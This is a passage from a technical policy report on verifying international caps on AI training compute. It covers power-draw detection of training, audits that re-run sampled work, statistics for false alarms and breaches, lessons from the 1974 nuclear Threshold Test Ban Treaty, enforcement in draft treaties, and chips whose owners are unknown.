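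Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 so that they did not have to rely on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, when the chip mostly moves data in memory and its power draw dips.

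Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69% in the models they list. For three of the disguises, the classifier still detected at least 99% of the recordings when they left that disguise out of its training examples. For the fourth, thinly spread LoRA, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip raised this to at least 98%. They had set the rule to add no false alarms on their main recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

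False alarms matter because most of the work at a site may be permitted. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw. Researchers have since published several such rates, but only for single chips or simulated data centres.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. The one trained on disguised examples detected all of his runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it labelled every recording of honest prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the shared runs. An inspector could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

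Kimpson's own method tests whether the current looks like that of the work the operator declared. He recorded one H200 generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, then fitted a model to those recordings alone. In later tests, the model wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second windows of text generation and 0.1% of idle windows. When he ran it continuously and raised an alarm only after it flagged three of five successive windows, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

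The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for a single chip, but if every chip at the example site behaved the same way, there would be about 114 false alarms an hour. The true rate is very uncertain, since only about half an hour of the test was text generation and none was prompt reading. Kimpson used one small model with 168 million parameters, while a commercial service may run many larger models under changing loads.

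The method also fails if the operator trains while inspectors are making the reference recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of declared work. Adding 18 windows of training to them hid one of the disguised runs completely and caused no alarms on honest work. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the reference recordings and later test the monitor with training they know about. Some of those tests should use well-disguised training, because Kimpson's faulty monitor still caught undisguised training.

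An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Both non-AI work and a training program that discards every update set it off, so an inspector still has to investigate the cause.

A single meter for the whole site would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a rhythm in the site's total power draw. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. The rhythm drifts, so their algorithm tracks it over time. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings per second, each averaging over no more than half a second.

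At that false-alarm rate, an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and his colleagues therefore also tested a method that combines the evidence from successive periods and has about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a whole day. The best disguise they found varies the amount of work in each training step. It escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in a small experiment it increased the compute needed to train the model equally well by 93%.

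Other machinery can produce a similar rhythm, including the chips' own power controls and servers that process large batches of inference. An operator could also hide the rhythm by using batteries to smooth the power draw. Some training is allowed at the example site, so the meter would detect a rhythm anyway. Inspectors could not tell from the meter whether that training took 540,000 chip-hours or a million.

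### How much computation a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies so much that a FLOP total is hard to check against energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an NVIDIA A100, depending mainly on the number format. Even in 16-bit format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, because some input values make the circuits switch more often.

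An operator can exploit this by declaring ordinary work, running it in the cheapest way and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. Two limits apply. The total energy must still be plausible for the declared work, and the hidden work has to fit into the remaining chip time. The energy limit is:

hidden operations ≤ ((r₁ − r₀) × declared operations + E) ÷ r₂

Here r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r₂ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and E is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else, such as keeping an idle chip powered.

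In the worst case, declared 16-bit work uses 42% of an A100's capacity. That work could draw from 144 to 287 watts, a difference of 143 watts. The power drawn apart from computation is uncertain by another 41 watts, so the operator could hide up to 184 watts of use. At 0.51 picojoules per 8-bit operation, this is enough for 3.6 × 10¹⁴ hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit speed. The chip can perform them with its remaining 58% of capacity because it runs twice as fast in 8-bit format.

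This is an upper bound, and an operator may not be able to achieve every favourable condition at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without using more energy than the declared work could explain. The table shows how further checks and assumptions reduce the bound. For scale, it applies the A100 results to the example site, which could perform 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at its 16-bit peak.

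| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | At the example site (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used, and the format of the declared work | up to 1.16 | 8.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the declared work's energy cost, from re-running it, and the chip's clock speed | up to 0.34 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Also that hidden work costs as much per operation as the language-model layers tested | up to 0.071 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
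| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | up to 0.059 | 4.5 × 10²³ |

The company in the example has 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP of headroom, and even under the lowest bound it could hide about twice that amount. Nobody has yet deployed a trustworthy way for inspectors to observe clock speed, and re-running the declared work without one barely improves on the first row. The lower rows also depend on assumptions about what the hidden work is. Power readings can support other evidence, but they can't confirm a total this close to the cap.

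### Auditing the declared total

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early audit scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory, and developers would keep enough information about each run to show how they produced those parameters. Inspectors could check the records by repeating parts of the training. Baker and colleagues extend the idea to inference and to chips without trustworthy logs. In the version that uses external sensors, inspectors re-run samples of the declared work on a separate, trusted cluster. They then check that the declared work adds up to the total use they expect from the sensor readings.

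The audit starts with inspectors comparing chip serial numbers with the site's inventory and checking that the reported chip-hours add up to 2.16 million. An unexplained gap of 100,000 chip-hours would be enough for 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Inspectors also need evidence that chips listed as broken or idle were not in use. This step covers only declared chips, so finding undeclared ones requires other methods.

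The hours also give an upper limit on the declared training. In 16-bit format, 540,000 chip-hours can produce at most 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company reports 40% of that, and the inspectors test this utilisation figure by re-running some of the work.

Before an inspection, the company divides its work into segments, such as ten minutes of training, and gives inspectors a hash of each segment's code, data, starting parameters and results. The inspectors choose which segments to check only after they have the hashes. The company then supplies the files for those segments, the inspectors confirm that the files match the hashes, and a trusted cluster repeats the calculation. Because the company has already submitted the hashes, it can't invent a convincing record after learning which segments the inspectors want.

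A re-run may give slightly different results even if the company is honest. Computers round the results of floating-point operations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Inspectors therefore have to check that the results match within a tolerance, instead of just comparing hashes. A wider tolerance makes it easier to cheat undetected. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is an unsolved problem.

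A successful re-run shows that the declared calculation gives the declared result, but not that the chips did nothing else during those hours. Suppose the company could serve its customers in 1.3 million chip-hours but reports 1.51 million. Every answer it gives inspectors could be genuine while the extra 210,000 chip-hours provide 3 × 10²³ FLOP of hidden training, enough to break the cap. So the inspectors have to measure how long the sampled inference takes when the software runs efficiently. Baker and colleagues consider estimating the best achievable utilisation another open problem.

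### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is misdeclared and inspectors check n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of segments is misdeclared, a check of one randomly chosen segment misses them with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. When 1% of segments are misdeclared, 299 checks find at least one of them with 95% probability.

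| Share of segments misdeclared | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of segments that need checking hardly depends on the total, so checking a large project means repeating only a small share of its training. Suppose the example company trained on 250 chips and divided the work into ten-minute segments. There would be 12,960 segments, and repeating 300 of them would take 12,500 chip-hours, about 2% of the training. A trusted cluster of 64 H100s could do that in about eight days if it worked as efficiently as the original and had enough memory for the model.

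Inspectors should choose f according to the violation they need to catch. To break the cap, the example company would have to hide at least 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, this takes 162,000 chip-hours, or about 11% of the hours it reports as inference. If each misdeclared segment consists entirely of hidden training, inspectors need only 27 checks of the inference hours for a 95% chance of finding one. If the company trains three times as fast, by using 8-bit format at 60% utilisation, it needs only 3.6% of the hours and inspectors need 83 checks. A company that declares 99% of the cap could break it with much less hidden training. At the original speed, this would take less than 0.5% of the inference hours, and inspectors would need about 640 checks.

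The formula assumes that the company can't predict or influence which segments are chosen, and that any part of the declared work could be chosen. If segments differ in size, each one's chance of being chosen should be proportional to its chip-hours. Otherwise a company could hide training in a few very large segments.

The formula also assumes that a check never misses a misdeclared segment. If a check catches only half of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − f/2)ⁿ, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598. The assumption is especially doubtful for padded inference, because the company can spread a little hidden work across all its segments. Detection then depends on how accurately one check can measure the excess time, and checking more segments may not help if the checks all have the same error.

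Accurately reported segments can also fail a check. If one in 1,000 fails because of rounding or faulty hardware, an honest company has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A failure should therefore lead to a second test before anyone treats it as evidence of cheating.

The checks also have to be spread throughout the window. At 300 checks over 90 days, inspectors make about 23 a week. If 11% of the inference hours are misdeclared at any given time, they have a 95% chance of finding a misdeclared segment within just over eight days. Leaving all the checks until the end could give the company three months to finish and copy the model.

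### Keeping secrets during an audit

The records that prove compliance can reveal much more than a FLOP total. To repeat a training segment, inspectors need the code, data and parameters that a company protects most carefully. Even a log without these files shows when the company starts large runs, how often its chips fail and how quickly it can assign more of them to a project.

External sensors have the same problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used signals from AI chips to reconstruct a model's design and parameters, and even the text a user had entered. An electric-current probe that can identify training might therefore also help a rival copy the model. The whole-site meter needs only two readings a second and would reveal less about each chip, but it is also less able to show which job broke the rules.

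In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) compares this with negotiations in 1963 over a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but visiting a site to find out also gave inspectors an opportunity to spy. The two governments signed a treaty that did not ban underground tests.

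For AI, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The inspectors' promise to ignore other information would not be enough. At the example site, a sealed device could read the chip logs and report only the 90-day total and any failed checks. The company would need to inspect the device's design and see every message it sent, and the inspectors would need to know that the company had not altered the device.

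Re-running work requires computers that both sides can trust. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that the parties physically secure together. The company could load the chosen segments, the cluster could report whether the results matched, and both sides could watch the files being erased. The cluster would still have to be large enough for frontier models, and each side would have to inspect any chips the other supplied.

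Daley refers to work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks. He cautions that this does not show that a whole monitoring system can be filterable when the opponent is a state. A state can combine harmless-looking totals with satellite images, hiring records and publications, or keep the totals until better AI can analyse them. He also expects attempts to protect secrets to make verification harder, because a company that withholds data leaves more doubt about its compliance, and the other side will then ask for more access.

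The choice of sample size involves the same conflict. Daley argues that governments have to decide how large a violation the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability, because technical evidence alone can't settle how much risk they should accept. Detecting misdeclaration in 0.5% of segments instead of 1%, with the same 95% probability, takes 598 re-runs instead of 299, so the company has to expose twice as many pieces of its work.

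## From a reading to a finding of breach

Even a careful audit produces an estimate, so a reading does not prove that a company exceeded the cap or stayed within it. A company that used 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days may get a reading of 1.02 × 10²⁴, and one that used 1.1 × 10²⁴ may get 9.8 × 10²³. The parties have to agree how far above the cap a reading must be before they treat it as evidence of a breach, and what they may do while the chips are still running.

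### Readings near the cap

A simple model of the error is:

measured use = true use × (1 + error)

The error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with standard deviation σ. About two thirds of readings fall within one σ of the true figure, and 95% within two. Most of the error comes from uncertainty about utilisation.

If the monitoring body raises an alarm whenever a reading exceeds a level L, a company whose true use is T sets it off with probability:

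1 − Φ((L/T − 1) ÷ σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. If the alarm threshold is set at the cap, a company at 95% of the cap sets off an alarm when its reading is more than 5.3% too high. That happens 30% of the time if σ is 10%, and 15% if σ is 5%. The table gives the chance of an alarm for other cases.

| True use, as a share of the cap | Alarm at the cap, σ = 10% | Alarm at the cap, σ = 5% | Alarm at 1.233 times the cap, σ = 10% | Alarm at 1.116 times the cap, σ = 5% |
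|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 30% | 15% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 97% | 11% | 39% |
| 1.2 | 95% | over 99.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 1.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With σ at 10%, raising the alarm level to 1.233 times the cap cuts the chance of a false alarm for a company exactly at the cap from 50% to 1%, but the chance of catching a company at 1.2 times the cap is then only 39%. Reducing σ to 5% allows a lower alarm level with the same 1% false-alarm rate, and raises the chance of catching that company to 92%. The European Commission's 30% tolerance, if it covers 95% of cases, corresponds to a σ of about 15%, which lowers the chance to 20% at the same false-alarm rate.

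The alarm level determines whether the company or its rivals bear the burden of measurement error. If the alarm is set at the cap and σ is 10%, a company that wants no more than a 1% chance of a false alarm has to stop at 81% of its allowance. If the alarm is set at 1.233 times the cap, the company can use its whole allowance at the same 1% risk, but its rivals have to accept that it could go well over the cap undetected.

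How strongly an alarm indicates a breach also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose one company in 20 uses 1.2 times the cap, the rest use 95% of it, and σ is 10%. An alarm set at the cap flags a third of all companies, and only 14% of those flagged have exceeded the cap. With the higher alarm level, 93% of flagged companies have exceeded it, but 61% of violators go undetected.

### Repeated readings and systematic error

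Under a rolling window the monitoring body can take a new reading every week, and each reading is another chance of a false alarm. If a company stays exactly at the cap all year and each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, four readings of separate 90-day windows will produce at least one false alarm 4% of the time. For 52 weekly readings, the figure would be 41% if their errors were independent.

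The errors in successive weekly readings are correlated, because their 90-day windows share 83 days. If the errors on different days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is roughly one in six. More than half the time, a false alarm is followed by another the next week, so a second alarm a week later is only weak confirmation of a breach. The monitoring body would learn more by measuring the same 90 days with a different method.

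Independent daily errors mostly cancel out over a long window. If each day's figure is off by 10% in a random direction, the total for 90 days of equal use is off by only about 1% (10% divided by the square root of 90). A 10% error in the total therefore has to come mainly from something that stays the same from day to day, such as a wrong utilisation figure. This is systematic error, and averaging does not remove it. After n readings of separate periods, the combined σ is:

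√(σₛ² + σᵣ²/n)

Here σₛ is the systematic part and σᵣ the random part. If they are 6% and 8%, a single reading has a σ of 10%. Averaging 16 readings reduces it to 6.3%, and no number of readings can reduce it below 6%.

A company can also exploit a known systematic error. If the method always reads 10% low at its site, the company can use 1.1 times the cap in every window and still show a reading of 99% of the cap. If the method reads 10% high, an honest company near the cap will trigger repeated alarms, and its rivals may take the repetition as proof of a breach.

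### The 150-kiloton dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union had an argument of this kind over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, with its 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the United States at first estimated the size of Soviet tests, their yield, from one type of seismic wave recorded outside the country. The formula was:

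magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

American scientists had fitted A and B mainly to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the Soviet test sites absorbs less, so the same explosion there looks bigger. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in 1965 in Alaska, which also lacks the hot rock.

Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. This corresponds to a σ of about 35%. Part of the uncertainty was systematic.

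When the treaty took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration later protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction had the same effect as lowering the alarm level, but was harder to notice because it changed the reading itself. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still read above 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected if every test complied.

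The physicists Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on not accounting properly for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* gives the accusers' view that after Washington cut its estimates, Soviet yields nearly doubled and again appeared to break the limit. Neither side was neutral, since Heritage is a conservative think tank and Paine worked for an environmental group that had arranged its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and Norwegian seismic readings for four of them agreed within 30%. That supports the seismologists, although the published yields were Moscow's own figures.

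Some officials also treated the margin of error as room for cheating. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being estimated at 150 or below. A country that cheats cannot choose the direction of a random error, so a 200-kiloton test might just as well have been estimated at 250.

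Seismologists could reduce random error by combining estimates from several types of wave. If each estimate has an uncertainty factor of K, combining Z independent estimates gives a factor of K^(1/√Z), so a factor of 2 falls to 1.6 with two estimates and 1.5 with three. To reduce systematic error, each country could announce the true yield of some explosions at each site, so that the other could calibrate its formula. Inspectors could similarly calibrate a compute meter by having the operator run a job whose FLOP count the inspectors already know.

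President Reagan wanted an on-site method instead. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. His administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study for Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurement would be about as good. In a joint trial in Nevada that year, the cable method measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation. The State Department declared the test compliant, and Soviet seismic measurements gave a yield of 140 kilotons.

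According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the protocols combined on-site measurement of the shock wave with seismic monitoring of every test planned above 50 kilotons, and that ratification followed in December. The parties resolved the dispute by agreeing on how to measure yields, and kept the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons.

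The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, either side could request consultations about them. A compute treaty could adopt the same rule, but it would have to define "slight" with a number. Otherwise, a company could deliberately exceed the limit twice a year and call both breaches unintended.

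### How much doubt to accept

Presidents Nixon and Ford had accepted the factor of two. They reasoned that the United States would detect a series of tests above the limit, and that a single undetected one would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration rejected the same margin, although seismologists could by then achieve a smaller one.

The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections a year was also political. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist, and that each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. Suppose instruments recorded 20 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspecting three at random would find the test 15% of the time, and inspecting seven would raise that to 35%, but no calculation can show whether 35% is enough to deter a government.

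Technical evidence does limit the reasonable range. Daley's example is decoupling, in which a country muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out and conceal. He expects similar disputes over compute, in which some people will present demands for impossible certainty as engineering requirements.

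Governments can make their choice explicit by first deciding how large a violation the system must catch. Suppose they want a 95% chance of catching a company at x times the cap, and a 1% chance of a false alarm for a company exactly at the cap. The largest error they can allow is:

σ = (x − 1) ÷ (2.33 + 1.64x)

This gives 4.7% for a company at 1.2 times the cap, 10% at 1.5 times and 18% at double the cap. Nixon and Ford's argument for tolerating a large error is weaker for AI, because a single run far above the cap might produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

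### From an alarm to a penalty

The monitoring body can set a low alarm level that prompts questions, and impose penalties only after a more precise measurement. Suppose a reading with σ at 10% sets off the first alarm if it exceeds the cap. Inspectors then measure again by an independent method with σ at 3%, and find a breach only if the second reading exceeds 1.07 times the cap. A company exactly at the cap fails both tests 0.5% of the time, and a company at 1.2 times the cap fails both 95% of the time. A single test with σ at 10% cannot come close to matching both rates, but the second measurement takes time.

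The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out steps for disputes between states. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, makes the main decisions by consensus.

| Step | What the draft provides | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | the accused state acknowledges the concern within 36 hours and clarifies within five days | an evasive answer |
| Inspection | the state gives access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision | either Council member refuses |
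| Pause | the technical body orders a pause if a run shows worrying capabilities, and a state halts and reports any run it finds above the cap | a Council member vetoes the order, or the state does not comply |
| Penalties | the Council requires more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or calls for sanctions | either Council member refuses |
| Protective action | a state may sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort | nothing in advance, though the Council reviews the action afterwards |

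These rules could work well against a company or a smaller state. They are weak between the United States and China, because each can block an inspection of its own sites and a penalty against itself. The other country could still impose its own sanctions, but the next step in the draft is sabotage or a military strike. Daley suggests graduated consequences that would fall between sanctions and force, such as closer inspection or suspending the other side's market access. If the treaty tied these consequences to a confirmed reading, neither country could veto them.

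False alarms also take up inspectors' time. If 20 companies in one country each used 95% of the cap, quarterly readings with σ at 10% and an alarm at the cap would produce about 24 false alarms a year. The draft allows at most 20 inspections of suspected sites per country per year. Many alarms could be resolved without using this quota, because declared data centres would have continuous monitoring anyway, but inspectors would still have to investigate them.

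### Whether the response comes in time

A response can prevent a breach only if:

delay before the reading + time to respond < remaining headroom ÷ speed of the chips

The draft allows five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access, so these steps can take six days even if the Council decides immediately, or seven if the reading arrives a day late. In those seven days, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would use about 24% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap, and 10,000 would use more than twice the cap.

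Inspectors could reach a 1,000-chip site in time if the process began when the company had used 76% of its allowance. At a site with more than about 4,200 chips, a company could use its entire allowance before inspectors had the right to enter, even if the process began when it had used none.

A treaty could deal with this by requiring the company to stop first and explain afterwards. A false alarm that stopped 10,000 chips for five days would then waste 1.2 million chip-hours. With the alarm at the cap and σ at 10%, a company using 95% of the cap would face such a stop in 30% of its windows. An automatic stop therefore needs either a higher alarm level or a more accurate meter.

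The draft by Scher and colleagues offers another solution, in which inspectors approve declared runs in advance and can refuse one that would break the cap. During an approved run, they can compare its progress with the company's estimate. These checks do not help if a company starts an undeclared run and reports it as inference.

Daley argues that a system gives information but no warning if it detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model. A later penalty may deter the next violation, but it cannot recall the copies. Article IV of the draft requires a state to halt a run above the cap and allows the run to resume only with the technical body's approval. It has no rule for the parameters already trained, which the company could still use. A treaty should require the company to hand them over or delete them, although inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

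### Who can stop a run

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses taxes to explain the difference between verification and enforcement. A tax office can audit past accounts and collect what someone owes, or an employer can withhold the tax before paying wages. A monitored total works like the audit, and an enforced limit like withholding.

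A legal order to stop a run requires no new hardware, and officials can weigh the evidence before issuing it. But the order works only if someone obeys it. Article IV places the duty to halt a run on the state where it takes place, and that state may be the one conducting it. On-site inspectors can refuse approval, but the draft gives them no switch to turn off the chips.

Limits built into chips would not depend on obedience in the same way. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe tamper-proof FLOP caps, in which a secure processor counts a chip's operations and shuts it down at a set total. They expect the most secure version to need several years of research. A cap on each chip also doesn't limit the total for a run spread over many chips. If 10,000 chips may each perform 10²¹ FLOP, together they can perform 10²⁵. The processors would have to share their counts and distinguish training from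 inference, because otherwise answering customers' questions would use up the training allowance.

Offline licensing gives each chip a limited number of operations, after which the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence. This works even without an internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) could be ready within a year, but a well-resourced state could tamper with it or forge licences.

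Built-in limits remove the delay between a reading and a response, but they don't remove measurement error. A counter that reads 10% low allows 10¹⁸ operations for every 9 × 10¹⁷ it records, and one that reads high stops a company that is still under the limit. A human official can ask for a second measurement before ordering a stop.

Licensing also changes what happens when the parties disagree. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Since the Council acts by consensus, the accused state could block the shutdown. If the chips instead needed a licence that both rivals had to renew, either could stop them by refusing. That limit is much stronger, but it would also let each state shut down AI-dependent hospitals, businesses and research in the other. Scher and colleagues mention shared licences and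 mutual kill switches as ways to discourage states from leaving the treaty, but their draft requires neither.

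## What the total misses: undeclared chips and more efficient training

Every declared total could be accurate and below the cap while someone trains a model on chips that the monitoring body doesn't know about. A total also measures operations, not capability, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP may produce a much more capable model in two years than it does today. More efficient training makes undeclared chips a bigger problem. If the parties want to hold back the same capability as efficiency improves, they have to lower the cap, and sites that were once too small to matter can then exceed it.

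### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

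Most of those million chips are probably doing ordinary work for owners who never had a reason to announce them. But at 40% utilisation, about 325 H100-equivalents are enough to reach one company's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If each missing chip has the capacity of an H100, the million could form about 3,000 clusters of that size, which together could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same period. A monitoring body that published a worldwide total would have to include that uncertainty, even if its readings from declared sites were precise.

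Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, about 3 million. It includes only sites big and visible enough to confirm from public sources, so governments that can demand sales records and question technicians should locate many more.

### How small a site can be found

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment best distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them on a small building stands out. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment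 as many ordinary buildings.

The table sets these differences beside what each site could do at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Use in 90 days, as a multiple of a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | a very large site, often publicly reported | 7 hours | 308 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling that is unusual for the building's size | 2.9 days | 31 |
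| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 293 days | 0.3 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Scher and colleagues similarly consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100.

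The evidence for the 10,000-chip figure is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies possible data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this single open analysis shows detection is possible at 10 MW, but not how small a site someone could find with more effort. A program that detects half of all small sites would still miss four in a row 6% of the time. Intelligence agencies may also have better, unpublished methods. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

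Electricity records are of limited help in finding small undeclared clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 325-chip cluster would draw about 0.3 MW, so it would fall in the second group. Many supermarkets and cold stores also draw more than 0.1 MW, and inspectors could not visit every site that does.

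To match what satellites can find, a cap would have to be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP per 90 days, the most that 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform at 40% utilisation. An undeclared site of 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach the single-run cap of 10²⁷ FLOP proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, but less than three days to reach the single-run cap in the MIRI draft. A treaty with a low cap therefore needs a way to account for chips other than searching for buildings.

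### Registers of chips

A register replaces much of the search with subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips certified as destroyed − chips found in declared sites

Inspectors can count production because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China has its own growing supply chain, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

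Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors monitor chips from the manufacture of the processor or memory until the finished chip is installed at a declared site. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Each state must submit a register of its larger clusters within 120 days of the treaty's start, listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip. Broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner can't remove chips from the count just by reporting them broken.

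The register has to be extremely accurate if the cap is low. A cluster of 325 chips contains one in every 62,000 chips in the world's stock. If factories made five million chips a year and the register lost track of 0.1% of them, the 5,000 missing chips would be enough for 15 such clusters. The loss matters much less if the missing chips are scattered among unconnected owners, but the subtraction doesn't show where they went. The remainder would also include legal holdings, because the draft exempts sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need sales records to separate those from missing chips.

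Chips made before the register began are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if states track all new production, they only have to search for chips that existed when the treaty took effect. That stock shrinks because AI chips typically last only a few years. If there were a million untraced chips at the start, and a quarter of those remaining failed or became useless each year, about 316,000 would be left after four years, still enough for almost a thousand clusters of 325 chips.

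Scher and colleagues also consider registering large sites first, for example those above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. This would quickly bring most computing capacity under monitoring but give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

Developers can spread training over many small sites, which is another reason to combine the declared total with chip registers and human sources, such as whistleblowers and staff interviews. Human sources become less useful as projects shrink, because a small site employs fewer people who could report it.

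### How fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers usually measure efficiency gains as the drop in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model that took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP last year takes 10²⁴ this year, efficiency has improved by a factor of 6. Better algorithms and better data both contribute.

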